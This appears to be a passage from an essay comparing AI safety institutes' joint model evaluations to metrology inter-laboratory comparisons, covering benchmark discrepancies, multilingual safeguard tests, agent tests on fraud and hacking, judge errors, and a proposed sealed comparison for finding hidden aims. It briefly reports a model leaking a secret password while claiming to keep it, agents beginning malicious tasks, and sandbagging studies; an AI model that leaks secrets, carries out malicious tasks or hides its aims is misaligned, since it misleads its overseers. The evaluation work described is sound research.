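In the pilot exercise in late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports accuracies of 96.4 ± 0.5 per cent for the US, 94.8 ± 0.6 for the UK and 89.9 for Singapore.

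The institutes then shared their code and logs. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2 per cent. The original error of about 6 points was more than ten times the uncertainty the US had stated. Singapore could have repeated its own test many times without noticing the error.

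A gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and the US. If the stated figures are standard uncertainties, the *E*ₙ score from the kilogram comparisons is

*E*ₙ = 1.6 / (2 × √(0.6² + 0.5²)) = 1.02

which is just outside the range for agreement. The gap is probably more significant than this suggests. The stated uncertainties are about what one would expect from the limited number of questions in the test, but both institutes used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have affected both results alike. The US and Singapore also used the same eight worked examples and ended up only 0.2 points apart, so the choice of examples may explain the UK's lower score.

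On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The scores were 82.7 ± 0.3 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 ± 0.4 for the UK. The *E*ₙ score for the US and the UK is about 9, although neither had made a mistake. The score depends on the prompt, so "the model's score on SQuAD 2.0" does not fully define a measurand.

The pilot is the closest thing to an inter-laboratory comparison that the network has published. It was not blind, since the teams met every week, but they published Singapore's first result alongside the corrected one.

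### Ten languages

In early 2025, nine members (all except the US) studied whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. The test set had 699 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated all or part of it into nine languages, including French and Telugu, and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third language model, and then people, judged whether each answer was acceptable.

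The human judges found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. The automated judge disagreed with them on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent).

An automated judge can miss most unacceptable answers and still rarely disagree with people. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 30 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 11 of these. It missed 63 per cent of the unacceptable answers but disagreed with people on fewer than 5 per cent of all answers, because most were acceptable. In a French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the secret as kept, even though the reply contained the password.

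The human verdicts, which served as the reference, were uncertain too. Four reviewers of the Korean answers sometimes disagreed sharply, and individual reviewers changed their minds on a second reading. Only one person judged the Telugu answers. The reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and what the automated judge had decided, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from following its decisions. Japan's team recommended hiding this information in future.

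Translation also changed the test items. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Another prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada, where the team judging the Cantonese answers worked. The equivalent problem in a chemistry comparison is a sample that changes on its way to the laboratory. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, giving reviewers clearer rules for borderline cases and running every test several times.

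The institutes divided most of the work in this exercise. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes mainly translated prompts and judged answers. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with slightly different computing set-ups. These repeats were a small inter-laboratory comparison, but the chapters on those languages do not show the repeat results next to Singapore's.

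### AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on its two parts in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore again ran the main tests for the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average.

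The pass rate mixes safety with competence, because an agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. Each result came from a single run. For a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks, the standard uncertainty is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or 4 percentage points, which is enough to account for many of the differences between languages.

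Automated judges did worse here than on conversations. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that their disagreement with people averaged about 23 per cent for one judge and 28 per cent for the other. In a typical case, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some automated judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The organisers had learned from the previous round and kept the automated verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet.

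In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same two benchmarks, of 40 and 79 tasks, on two open models. They started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the available tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

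The analysis pooled all the runs in one statistical model, with terms for the tasks, the AI models and the settings but none for the institute. If one institute's set-up gave slightly lower scores, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of whatever setting that institute had changed. Comparing the institutes' baseline results would be a simple way to check.

The published accounts also differ on one finding. Seah and colleagues report that a higher temperature reduced the success of "Model E" and left "Model F" unaffected, while UK AISI's summary reverses the two models.

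| | Pilot | Languages | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | UK, EU, Australia |
| What several institutes measured | Two of three benchmarks | Japanese and Mandarin tests | Human judgements of the English results | The baseline |
| Reference | Known answers | Human judgement | Human judgement | Whether the agent solved the task |
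| Uncertainty | Stated by the UK and US | One run per language | One run per language | 95 per cent intervals |

### From joint tests to common guidance

The network appears to have run no fourth exercise as of December 2026 and has instead been writing down good practice. UK AISI's statement *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) records agreement that evaluators should report uncertainties and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

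The first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model by the same criteria, and check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It is more flexible about prompts, since an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need a different prompt for each model, whereas one who wants to compare prompts should hold everything else constant. This distinction would have prevented the SQuAD disagreement.

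The guide covers tests of capability but not tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Searches for hidden aims address questions of propensity. When the network met in Seoul that month, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said that trust in AI depends on a shared understanding of why systems behave as they do, but the network's tests so far measure only their behaviour.

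### What measurement institutes do

National measurement institutes have their own AI programmes, mostly separate from the network. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's counterpart to NIST, sets out its plans in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. NPL has worked on AI that reads heart traces and mammograms, on the uncertainty of data from wearable devices, and on pollen classification. It wants to supply standard datasets, show how uncertainty passes through AI systems, and eventually offer an on-demand service that assesses specific aspects of them.

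NPL acknowledges that measurement institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies, that their thoroughness makes rapid work difficult, and that others should probably handle continuous certification of AI products. Their advantage is independence, since they can work with competing companies without a commercial interest in the result.

NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the first three tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Like the network's exercises, these tasks test performance.

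Work at Germany's PTB comes closer to interpretability. Stefan Haufe, a researcher there, argues in *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025) that tools for explaining AI cannot assure anyone of a system's quality until somebody has assured the quality of the tools. The EU's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. Haufe proposes that a company recommending a tool for this purpose should state:

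- what the tool is for;
- which well-defined property of the system its output describes;
- why that information serves the purpose;
- what the tool assumes about the model and data;
- how accurate and precise it is, based on a mathematical guarantee or on enough representative tests;
- how to use it and act on its output;
- how it can fail, and with what consequences.

For example, if a tool gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, the company should provide evidence that about 95 per cent of them contain the true value. Few current interpretability tools could meet the accuracy requirement.

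### An important input with no link to the target

Haufe's work on suppressor variables shows why a tool's output needs a definition. A suppressor variable is an input that has no statistical link to the target but helps a model by cancelling noise in another input.

Suppose a model has to recover a voice signal, *y*, from two microphones. The first picks up the voice plus the hum of a refrigerator, *h*, so *x*₁ = *y* + *h*. The second stands beside the refrigerator and picks up only the hum, so *x*₂ = *h*. Let *y* and *h* each be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely.

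| *y* | *h* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *y* every time. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a method that judges importance by the size of the weights rates both microphones equally important. But the second microphone contains no information about the voice. Its average reading is 0 whether *y* is 1 or −1, and its covariance with *y* is

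(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 4 = 0

The method's arithmetic is correct, because the model's accuracy depends on the second microphone. Without it, the best linear prediction is *x*₁ / 2, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. But a user would be wrong to take "important" to mean "related to the target". For example, a doctor might conclude that a harmless blood marker is a sign of disease when the model uses it only to correct another measurement.

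Likewise, in a probe for deception, a neuron with a large weight may carry no information about deception and merely cancel noise from other neurons. If one laboratory ranked neurons by their weights and another by their covariance with the label, they could publish very different lists even if neither made an error.

### What an interpretability comparison would need

The institutes would first need access to a model's weights. This is easy for open models such as Llama and Gemma, which the network has already tested. For a closed model, the developer would have to give several institutes the same access, including permission to change activations, and the institutes would need a secure place to work.

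They would also need new reference models whose contents remained secret until everyone had reported. AISI's experience from its sandbagging game would help.

The institutes should first agree to measure something almost trivial, such as how much a model's score on 1,000 fixed prompts falls when one named component's activations are replaced with their average over a fixed set of texts. In principle they should all get the same number, but the GSM8K results suggest that at first they would not. Once they had found the faults in their software, they could move on to harder questions, such as the probability that each of 20 models has a hidden aim. Haufe's list could serve as the entry form, much as the kilogram comparisons required a peer-reviewed uncertainty budget.

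One institute would have to act as the pilot laboratory, which prepares the items, writes the instructions, collects every result before the participants see one another's, and publishes the report. Singapore did much of this for the network, but it also ran most of the tests. It might be better for an AI institute to build the models and a measurement institute such as NPL to keep the answers and score the results. NIST could also fill the second role, since it has already run sealed tests of this type in the TrojAI programme.

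No institute appears to have publicly proposed such a comparison. NPL's paper does not mention one, and after Seoul the network planned further guidance focused particularly on agents.
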